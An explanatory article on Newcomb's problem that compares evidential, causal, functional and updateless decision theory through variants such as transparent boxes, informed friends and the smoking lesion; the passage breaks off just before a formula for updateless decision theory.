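# One-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the boxes are visible or the agent is a predictable program

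## Newcomb's problem and the two standard answers

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast this choice. She put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this but not what is in box B.

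| | Predictor expected one-boxing (box B full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (box B empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whichever prediction was made, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But if the predictor is good, a one-boxer is far more likely to get $1,000,000 than nothing, and a two-boxer is far more likely to get $1,000 than $1,001,000. The likely payoff from one-boxing is therefore $999,000 higher.

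The physicist William Newcomb, who worked at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the puzzle around 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal. Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969, which led to what the Journal of Philosophy called "Newcombmania", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Martin Gardner then described the problem in his Scientific American column, and many readers wrote in. In Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick reported that 89 of the first 148 letters favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed some form of cheating or held that the situation was impossible. By contrast, more professional philosophers chose both boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%) in a 2020 survey reported in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

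### The evidential calculation

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each act by its expected value conditional on the agent's doing it. Richard Jeffrey proposed the rule in a 1965 book, and Jeffrey, in *Decision*, calls the quantity an act's "desirability". Written out:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here a is an act and s runs over the possible states of the world, which in this case are "box B is full" and "box B is empty". P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that the agent does a, and u(a, s) is the value of the outcome. Suppose that value is proportional to money and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use. Then:

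V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an agent who follows EDT takes one box, and it isn't close.

The predictor can be much less accurate than this without changing the answer. If her accuracy is R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more whenever R is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and considered the puzzle solved. The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that it would rise to 0.55 if the larger prize were only ten times the sum in box A.

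R has to be the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and also for two-boxers, not just her overall success rate. Of the 126 early letter-writers in Gardner's column who chose a side, 89 favoured one box, so someone who always predicted one-boxing would have been right in about 71% of cases, well above the threshold. But that predictor puts the million in box B for everybody, so even on EDT the agent should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value on EDT only when the agent's choice is evidence about what box B contains.

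Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate. Even at that accuracy, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff by the formula, $600,000 compared with $401,000. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave. Many philosophers have since worked with a predictor who is right 90% of the time.

### The dominance argument and the causal calculation

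The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that box B is already full or already empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If it is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only box B yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in each case, however accurate the predictor is. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing because it is better in every state.

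Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it. She mistakenly treats passing as independent of studying. Dominance reasoning works only if the states are independent of the act, and Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, traces the whole dispute to two readings of "independent". If the states must be probabilistically independent of the act, dominance does not apply to Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing makes a full box B more probable. If they need only be causally independent, it does apply, because one-boxing has no effect on whether the box is full.

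Causal decision theory (CDT) adopts the causal reading: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It has several formulations. The philosopher David Lewis's is the simplest to apply:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a, K)

Each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. In Newcomb's problem there are two that matter, one with box B full and one with it empty. The formula contains P(K) where EDT would have P(K | a), so the probabilities stay the same from one act to the other. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full:

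U(one-boxing) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p.

A causal decision theorist who has decided to two-box should expect that the predictor foresaw it, and should put p at about 0.01. She is therefore not trying to outwit the predictor, though people sometimes interpret her reasoning that way, as several of Gardner's readers did. Her formula then values two-boxing at $11,000, the same as the evidential figure. The two camps agree about what two-boxers can expect to earn but disagree about what they give up, which is $990,000 on the evidential calculation and $10,000 on the causal one.

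Robert Stalnaker first suggested this solution in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He replaced P(s | a) with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then s would hold". Since the act does not cause the prediction, that probability is the same for both acts. In the published letter, Stalnaker (1980) grants that a two-boxer should bet against finding the million and a one-boxer should bet on it. But he argues that the two-boxer has no reason for regret, because by choosing differently she "could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts". Lewis called the evidential approach "an irrational policy of managing the news".

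Some one-boxers think a perfect predictor settles the problem, because the choice is then simply between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, arguing that although the one-boxer is sure to get her million, she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply that their choice is smarter because they leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers leave with $1,000.

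Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies that the two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing when they chose. The riches "were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed CDT in a 1978 paper, had made the same point: a good enough predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Schwarz compares the one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than people in economy, though nobody gets rich by flying business class. On this view, we should compare what each agent received with what was available to her. The successful one-boxer took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, develops this idea into a proposal that the mark of a rational agent is the wealth she creates over the long run, not the wealth she ends up with.

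Lewis did not think this reply should move a one-boxer, because a predictor cannot play the same trick on every theory of rationality. She can make EDT's followers poor for being rational only if she takes them by surprise. Suppose she announces that she will leave a million for whoever is about to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. Once people believe her, making that choice is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT gives it the higher expected value and counts it as rational, which contradicts the assumption that it was irrational. A two-boxer can therefore believe that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but a one-boxer can consistently deny it, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

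Yudkowsky and Soares attack the reply differently. They agree that some problems are rigged. For example, a predictor might pay exactly the people who follow the rule "pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet", and their success would be no evidence of whether the rule is a good one. But Newcomb's predictor cares only what the agent will decide, not how she reaches the decision, so anybody can qualify for the million by predictably taking one box. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects more directly to the two-boxer's aim. Once the agent has concluded that she will two-box, the only aim that could justify it is "getting more than I would if I were to one-box", and the paper denies that this aim is intelligible. A causal decision theorist will answer that choosing well just means getting more than the alternative would have brought, so this objection seems unlikely to convert anyone.

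A causal decision theorist can also compromise by holding that it is rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, because this causes the predictor to fill the box. On this view, one-boxing is still irrational when it is time to choose. The position is consistent, but it implies that a rational person would, given the chance, train herself to act irrationally.

### The smoking lesion

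If Newcomb's problem were the only test, the money that one-boxers win would count heavily for EDT. The standard case against EDT is the smoking lesion, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980. It imagines a world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion must decide whether to smoke. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

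Nearly everyone says yes. Smoking adds $1,000 of enjoyment whether or not she has the lesion. Yet smoking is a sign of the lesion. If we suppose for simplicity that it is a perfect sign, the evidential expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for abstaining and $11,000 for smoking. A follower of EDT therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the arterial lesion.

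The correlation does not have to be so strong. Jeffrey works through the hypothesis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously in the 1950s, that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop cancer. With Jeffrey's illustrative numbers, a smoker has a 9.3% chance of cancer if she continues and a 2.5% chance if she quits, and quitting scores 1.8 units higher on the evidential calculation. But if she learned which form of the gene she had, continuing would score higher, by 4.2 units with the bad form and 4.96 with the good one.

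Nozick had used a similar case in his reply to Gardner's readers. A man may have inherited a fatal disease along with a tendency towards scholarship, and he chooses baseball over graduate school to make it more likely that he is healthy. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". But he cautioned that whatever makes this case clear and Newcomb's problem difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who argues from the parallel needs to explain why Newcomb's problem seems so much harder.

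Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. The lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, and the agent can feel whether she has that desire. Once she has taken the desire into account as evidence about the lesion, smoking gives her no further evidence, so on EDT she may as well smoke. This is a problem for one-boxers because the same argument can be made in Newcomb's problem. If the agent can already infer from her inclinations what the predictor foresaw, her choice adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that versions of EDT that recommend smoking for this kind of reason also recommend two-boxing.

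That seems to leave a choice between EDT, which recommends one-boxing and not smoking, and CDT, which recommends two-boxing and smoking. But a causal decision theorist should recognise at least one difference between the cases. She would accept a binding promise to one-box that took effect before the prediction, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would refuse a binding promise never to smoke, because it would have no effect on the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory builds on this difference to recommend one-boxing and smoking.

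### What the standard problem assumes

Both calculations rest on conditions that authors often leave unstated. Neal spells them out, and variants of the problem change three of them.

The first is that the prediction stays hidden. The agent knows the rules and the predictor's accuracy, but she cannot see into box B, as she could if both boxes were transparent, and nobody tells her what is there. Neal requires more generally that nothing she knows should change her probability that the predictor is right, given either choice. Otherwise she might have private reasons to think she is an exception, and she could not use R in the evidential formula.

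The agent is also a human being. She can reconsider after the boxes are full, and the predictor has to judge her from an examination and perhaps her history. If the agent were a computer program, the predictor could read its source code, the text that determines what the program will do, or run a copy of it.

Finally, the agent knows little about how the predictor works. Nozick suggested a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains, without giving further detail. Neal allows the agent some information about the method, as long as it does not reveal the prediction. An agent who knew the full method and what the predictor had learned about her might be able to work out what is in box B without opening it.

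## When someone else can see into the boxes

Suppose box B has a glass back. A friend of the agent sits behind it and can see whether the million is there, but the agent still can't. Everything else is the same. Many two-boxers think this change makes the right choice obvious.

In 1974, Nozick imagined a transparent box while answering letters from Gardner's readers. One of them, the Columbia physicist Mohan Kalelkar, had questioned the first step of the dominance argument, which is that the million is already in the box or already absent. He suggested that box B might have no definite contents until the agent opens it. He compared this to quantum mechanics, where an electron fired at a barrier with two slits takes no definite path through either of them. Nozick replied by imagining that the box is transparent on the far side and that someone has been staring into it for a week. If Kalelkar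 were right, adding this observer would significantly change the decision problem, and Nozick thought it plainly did not. He used the observer to show that the contents are settled before the choice, but did not give the observer an opinion about what the agent should do.

Other writers gave the observer an opinion about the choice. George Schlesinger argued for two-boxing in 1974 from the advice that a well-meaning observer would give, and Weber (2016) lists three replies that appeared by 1981 and describes them as largely intuitive. In Slate's version, the observer is the agent's wife, and the agent knows that she wants him to take both boxes. In Gary Drescher's 2006 version, the agent can ask a friend which choice will leave her richer. She soon realises that she need not ask him, because he will answer "both boxes" whatever he sees.

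### The informed-friend argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Whatever the friend sees in box B, he wants the agent to take both boxes.
2. The agent knows this before she chooses.
3. If an agent knows what a better-informed well-wisher would advise, she should do it.
4. Therefore, the agent should take both boxes.

Premise 1 is the dominance argument from the friend's point of view, and he can accept it without being a causal decision theorist. Because he has seen the contents, the agent's choice gives him no evidence about them, so even a friend who follows EDT hopes that she will take both boxes. I think the argument is so persuasive because he wants what she wants, may even share her decision theory, and knows more than she does.

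*Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells 2017) uses a choice among three closed boxes to show why Premise 3 has to be worded carefully. The middle box contains $9. One of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other is empty, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A friend who could see inside would never recommend the middle box, and the agent knows this. She should still take it, because guessing between the outer boxes would bring her only $5 on average. This is consistent with Premise 3, which applies only when the agent knows which choice the friend would recommend, as she does in Newcomb's problem.

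### Why the advice makes no difference to EDT

One-boxers reply that advice which would be the same in either case tells the agent nothing about the box. Suppose the friend shouts "Take both!" He was certain to shout this if box B was full, and equally certain to shout it if box B was empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Bayes' rule gives:

P(full | one-boxing, advice) = (1 × 0.99) / (1 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01) = 0.99

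P(full | two-boxing, advice) = (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 0.01

These are the probabilities she had before he spoke. One-boxing is still worth $990,000 on EDT and two-boxing is still worth $11,000.

A one-boxer overrules her better-informed friend on the grounds that he is comparing the two acts with the contents already given, whereas her choice is evidence to her about what he sees. If 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers each had a friend behind the glass, about 99 of the one-boxers' friends would see a million dollars and wish in vain for another thousand. About 99 of the two-boxers' friends would see an empty box and get their wish for the extra thousand. A one-boxer would rather have the million, even if her friend is disappointed.

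The one-boxer therefore accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. She can still defer to better-informed advisers, except where her own choice is evidence about what they have seen. This lets her follow expert advice in ordinary life, since a patient's decision to take a pill is not usually evidence about what the doctor saw on the scan. Two-boxers will suspect that she made the exception to save her conclusion. They accept all of her arithmetic, including the point that the advice is uninformative. But they reject EDT's rule for turning the arithmetic into a choice, because disappointing her friend cannot change whether the box he sees is empty or full.

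### If the friend can signal

The calculation changes if the friend can reveal what he sees. Suppose he taps the table if box B is full and keeps still if it is empty, and the agent knows he never gets this wrong. After a tap, her probability that the box is full is 1 whichever act she considers, so two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If he keeps still, the values are $1,000 and $0. EDT now recommends two-boxing in both cases.

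Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make the same switch for a different reason. They assume a predictor who is right 90% of the time, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. If these averages were all they knew for sure, they would take one box, because they could not rule out that their choice influences the prediction. If box B became transparent, they would take both, because they think seeing the contents makes the agent more confident that the contents do not depend on her choice. EDT does not need this explanation, because someone who already knows what is in the box cannot get further evidence about it from her own choice.

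The signal has to be extremely reliable to have this effect. Suppose the friend is peering through dirty glass and his signal is right only 90% of the time, whatever the agent goes on to do. With the 99% predictor, the expected values on EDT are:

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Signal indicates a full box | $998,879 | $84,333 |
| Signal indicates an empty box | $916,667 | $2,121 |

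So EDT recommends one-boxing even when her friend has just signaled that box B is empty. If she one-boxes, it is more likely that her friend misread the box than that the predictor misjudged her. EDT would recommend two-boxing only if his signal were wrong less than about once in 99,000 times.

### Paying not to be told

A follower of EDT who expects a perfectly clear signal has a reason to prevent it. Isaacs and Levinstein examine this in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), using a case they call Optional Newcomb. Before the agent chooses, the experimenters say they will reveal what is in box B unless she pays them $1. The predictor is very good at predicting both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take. As usual, the million is in box B only if the predictor expects her to one-box.

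The agent reasons backwards from the second choice. If she knows what is in the box, she will take both, whether it is full or empty. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left box B empty. If she doesn't know, she will one-box, and the predictor will probably have foreseen that too. With 99% accuracy:

V(letting them tell her) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

V(paying $1) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1 = $989,999

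By this reckoning, she should be willing to pay far more than a dollar to stay ignorant, up to $979,000. Even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time, she should be willing to pay up to $799,000. A follower of CDT would pay nothing, since she will take both boxes anyway and the information does her no harm.

Schwarz removes the fee for looking into the box. In his version, the predictor has already taken into account how the agent will respond to the free offer, and EDT tells her to decline it. This conflicts with the principle, which sounds like common sense, that one should look before deciding if looking is free. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this principle in 1967, showing that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because the agent can always ignore it and do what she would have done otherwise.

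Good's proof assumes that the states are probabilistically independent of the agent's acts. This assumption fails for a follower of EDT facing Newcomb's predictor, because agreeing to look is strong evidence that the box is empty. She also cannot count on ignoring what she sees, because under EDT she will prefer to take both boxes once she has looked.

EDT is not the only theory that can recommend refusing free information. Schwarz describes a case where an agent who follows CDT expects $1 if she leaves a note unread. If she reads the note, she will take the box whose colour it names, which has only a 90% chance of containing the dollar, so she expects only $0.90. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's principle may be false. They would replace it with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and they think looking first is rational only when it is a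 way of doing this. In Optional Newcomb, looking doesn't make the act depend on the answer, because an EDT agent who looks will take both boxes whatever she finds.

Isaacs and Levinstein don't treat Optional Newcomb as the worst case for EDT either. The agent is paying to stop her later self from making a choice she now regards as a mistake. If she could commit that later self to one-boxing, she would do so and keep the dollar. Her dollar does at least buy a different decision later on.

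They therefore offer a case in which no later decision is at stake. Kidnappers have secretly tossed a fair coin, and they will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers then wipe his memory of the round, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

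John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he is someone who pays, the light could be a second-round light that he rigged, and then he learns nothing new from it. It could also be a real red light that followed a green one, and then heads and tails are equally likely. His probability of torture if he pays is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. Under EDT, he should pay, even though paying affects neither the coin nor the torture.

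Under both CDT and functional decision theory, he should keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that Lewis was right to accuse EDT of managing the news, but that Newcomb's problem was a poor example of this fault. Other theories recommend one-boxing without managing the news. The argument depends on a disputed view about what John learns from a red light when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one rival view, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and then paying no longer lowers his probability of torture.

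### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

The standard argument for two-boxing assumes that it is never rational to choose a causally dominated act. One act causally dominates another if it is better in every state and the agent knows that she cannot influence which state obtains. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers themselves, but they think this principle is false.

In one of their counterexamples, a firefighter has calculated the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. People will die if she stops to recalculate. She should take the middle door, even if the right-hand door dominates the others and she has not had time to notice.

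In their more surprising counterexample, an ideal reasoner must press a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives whatever is in the box of the same colour. A predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has put $100 in the box she expected the agent not to choose and left the other empty. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. But the predictor has scanned only half of the agent's brain, and her predictions are right 90% of the time for right-handed presses and only 50% of the time for left-handed ones.

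| | $100 in white box | $100 in black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Whichever button the agent presses, and wherever the money is, she gets $5 more by using her right hand. But people who use their right hand find the $100 one time in ten and average $15, while people who use their left hand average $50. Spencer and Wells say that the agent should use her left hand, even though that act is causally dominated.

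This example is also a problem for a loose version of the informed-friend argument. She knows that a friend who could see into these boxes would always want her to use her right hand. But he would also tell her which button to press, and she can't work that out for herself. If she uses her right hand without knowing which button to press, she loses $35 on average.

One-boxers will say they have been arguing just this about Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells reply, much as Lewis did, that one-boxers are richer only because they nearly always have more money in front of them. In the button game, right-handers and left-handers all choose with $105 in the room, so the right-handers do worse only because of their own choices. A one-boxer may wonder why the total matters, since in both games the predictor arranges the money according to what she expects the agent to do.

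Their other reply, about what the agent can know, is harder to dismiss. If she decides to press the white button with her right hand, she should expect the $100 to be in the black box, and so think that the black button would have been better. If she switches to the black button, the same thing happens. Newcomb's problem is stable by comparison, because an agent who decides to take both boxes still knows that two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing would have.

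Spencer and Wells build a new argument for two-boxing on this difference. The "actual value" of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. She usually doesn't know which option has the highest actual value. Sometimes she does, and would still be in a position to know it on the supposition that she chooses that option. They call this "stable access" to actual value, and their Objective Argument runs:

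1. If an agent has stable access to the fact that one option has the highest actual value, rationality requires her to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has stable access to the fact that two-boxing has the highest actual value.
3. Therefore, rationality requires her to take both boxes.

Neither the firefighter nor the button-presser has stable access to the best option, so they are not counterexamples to this argument. The argument also improves on the informed-friend argument. The friend behind the glass can see the actual value of each option, and the agent should follow his advice if she knows all of it and would still know it after deciding to follow it.

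Spencer and Wells regard the second premise as uncontroversial, but *Two-boxing is irrational* would presumably reject it, since that paper denies that "more than I would get by one-boxing" is an intelligible aim. Most one-boxers have to reject the first premise instead. Spencer and Wells think this commits these one-boxers to saying that even the objectively best choice, the one a fully informed person would pick out, is not the option with the highest actual value.

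Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, suggested to them that the objectively best option could instead be the one with the highest "e-actual value", as they call it. This is the value the agent would expect from an option if she knew every fact about which her choice gives her no evidence. Her choice does give her evidence about the contents of box B, so those are not among the facts she is assumed to know, and one-boxing comes out as objectively best.

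Spencer and Wells test this suggestion on another frustrating predictor. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes. If the predictor expected her to take a box, it put $100 in the other one, and if it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells agree that the rational choice is the envelope. But if the $100 is in the first box, it seems clear that taking that box would be objectively best, even though the agent can't know this. Ahmed's suggestion implies that the envelope is objectively best, because the agent's choice is evidence about where the money is, so the calculation has to leave out its location. A one-boxer could accept this result, but she would have to tell a friend who can see the $100 that he is wrong about which option is best.

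## How functional and updateless decision theory reach one-boxing

An agent who follows EDT takes one box because her choice is evidence that the million is there. Functional decision theory (FDT) leads to the same choice for a different reason. It treats her decision as the output of a function, much as 4 is the output of "2 + 2", and assumes that a good predictor has already computed the same function. Under FDT, she should choose the output that would have the best results everywhere the function is computed, including in the predictor's forecast.

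### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too. Neither calculator affects the other, but they compute the same sum, so their answers must match unless one malfunctions, for example because a cosmic ray hits it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both systems compute it. In Newcomb's problem, the two systems are the agent and the predictor's model of her, which could be a mental picture, notes on paper or a computer simulation. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is like a calculator that gets one sum in a hundred wrong.

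Subjunctive dependence is more than correlation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. It is also broader than causation. Calculators built independently by humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe would give the same answers, even without the shared history that might explain why two calculators on Earth agree. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if the answer had been different.

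The analogy assumes that the predictor's model computes the same function as the agent, which is harder to establish for two minds or programs than for two calculators.

### The three rules compared

Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which makes them easy to compare. After observing x, the agent chooses the act a that maximises:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

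CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E is the expected value, V is the value of the outcome, and Obs is what the agent has observed. P is her probability distribution, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of her decision function, given P, G and the observation x.

An EDT agent adds "I do a" to her beliefs and revises her probabilities for everything that correlates with it. A CDT agent uses Pearl's "do" operator to set her act to a in her causal model, then recalculates only the probabilities of things the act affects. In that model her act doesn't affect the prediction, so her probabilities for the prediction don't change.

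FDT keeps the "do" operator but applies it to the output of the decision function. In FDT's graph, arrows lead from that output to both the act and the prediction, so the two change together. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) places FDT between EDT and CDT in how much else an agent imagines changed when she imagines acting differently. Under EDT she imagines a great deal of the world changed, and under CDT as little as possible.

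The formulas also treat observations differently. EDT and CDT condition on Obs = x, so the agent discards every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen. FDT does not condition on Obs = x, so her observation determines which output she is choosing, but the other possibilities stay in the calculation. This makes no difference while box B is closed but matters a great deal when she can see inside.

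### Why an FDT agent takes one box

In the standard problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the agent first supposes that her function outputs "one-box". She then takes only box B, which has a 0.99 probability of being full, so the expected value is $990,000. If she supposes instead that the function outputs "two-box", she takes both boxes, but the probability that box B is full falls to 0.01 and the expected value is $11,000.

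The figures are the same as under EDT, but the FDT agent lets the probability vary with her choice for a different reason. She thinks the predictor has modelled her decision function, and she would ignore a correlation that had no such basis. She does not think her choice sends a signal into the past.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should not change her mind at the last moment and take the other $1,000 as well, even though knowing that she is a one-boxer makes her 99% sure that the box is full. To consider taking both, she would have to imagine her function giving a different output, and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty.

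Yudkowsky and Soares also reply this way to the dominance argument. A two-boxer compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. A causal decision theorist can reply that the money, unlike a sum, is a physical thing that is already in the box or not. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that every theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed. Dominance therefore cannot settle which theory is right, and they prefer to judge theories by how well their followers do.

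### Why she smokes

In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion causes both the love of smoking and the cancer. Nothing in the agent's body predicts her decision, so neither the lesion nor the cancer depends on the output of her decision function.

To calculate this, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines what she wants. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it she values smoking at −$1. She therefore runs one of two decision functions, and she does not know which. Consider the function that likes smoking. Let p be the probability that she has the lesion, and q the probability that the other function would also output "smoke". She has a 1% chance of escaping cancer with the lesion and a 99% chance without it, so:

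Value of "smoke" = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Value of "refrain" = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000. The chance of cancer is the same in both lines because changing the function's output does not change p.

The smoking lesion problem is strange because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They also think it is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be a sign of the lesion.

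Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give a better test in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An artificial trading agent has invested in a company and estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal there, which would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The agent receives the message, which explains all this.

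An EDT agent pays because, once the message has arrived, paying implies that there is no scandal and that the agent loses $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, an agent disposed to pay should expect to lose 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million, or $100.2 million, while an agent disposed to refuse should expect to lose only $0.6 million.

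FDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay. On FDT, the agent's output affects whether the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal. The tickle defence fails here because an EDT agent would pay even if it knew its own inclinations perfectly.

### Supposing the impossible

FDT requires the agent to suppose that her decision function gives an output it cannot give. If the function outputs "one-box", it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 must be 7336. The conditional "If this function had output 'two-box', the box would probably be empty" is therefore a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such conditionals.

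Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents reasoned the same way, they could conclude both that the box would be empty if the function output "two-box" and that it would be full. Schwarz asks why the agent should not suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who two-boxes, which is possible.

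Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and that an FDT agent needs only the small part of this skill required to work out how a predictor would have responded. This shows that people can reason about such conjectures when they don't know the answer, but it doesn't tell us how to assign probabilities once the agent has worked out what her function does. For now, someone has to draw the graph for her, with an arrow from the function to the prediction and none from the function to the lesion.

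### The precommitment test

Yudkowsky had earlier distinguished the two problems without relying on counterpossibles, by noting that a CDT agent would bind herself in advance to one-box but not to give up smoking. Promising to one-box raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to make that promise. The philosopher Simon Burgess argued in 2004 that CDT recommends paying for such commitments. She would refuse to promise not to smoke even if the promise were free.

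So even by CDT's standards, a predictor differs from a lesion. This difference undermines the argument that one-boxing must be irrational because it resembles giving up smoking. But it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational after the prediction, because the CDT agent values the promise to one-box only for its effect on the predictor. If she is offered the chance to make that promise an hour after the predictor has left, she will expect it to cost her $1,000.

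A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would make herself one-box for all future predictions, but would still two-box wherever the predictor had already examined her. Soares and Fallenstein think this reveals a flaw in CDT. Burgess accepts that a rational agent's recommendations can change over time in this way. An FDT agent doesn't need to promise to one-box, because she would do so anyway.

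### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program with access to its own source code, in a world that is itself a larger program that includes and runs this one. The smaller program receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. It should work out what would happen in the world for each output it could return, then return the one with the best result.

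In Dai's first version, the agent looked for the best output for the input it had received. Dai, as quoted in *UDT1.01*, had assumed that these choices would add up to the best overall strategy, but then found an apparent counterexample. A simple case shows how this assumption can fail. Two copies of a program sit in separate rooms, labelled 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own label has no reason to prefer either button, and because the copies reason alike, they may well press the same one.

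Dai's revised version solves this by choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The copies can then settle on "left if labelled 1, right if labelled 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

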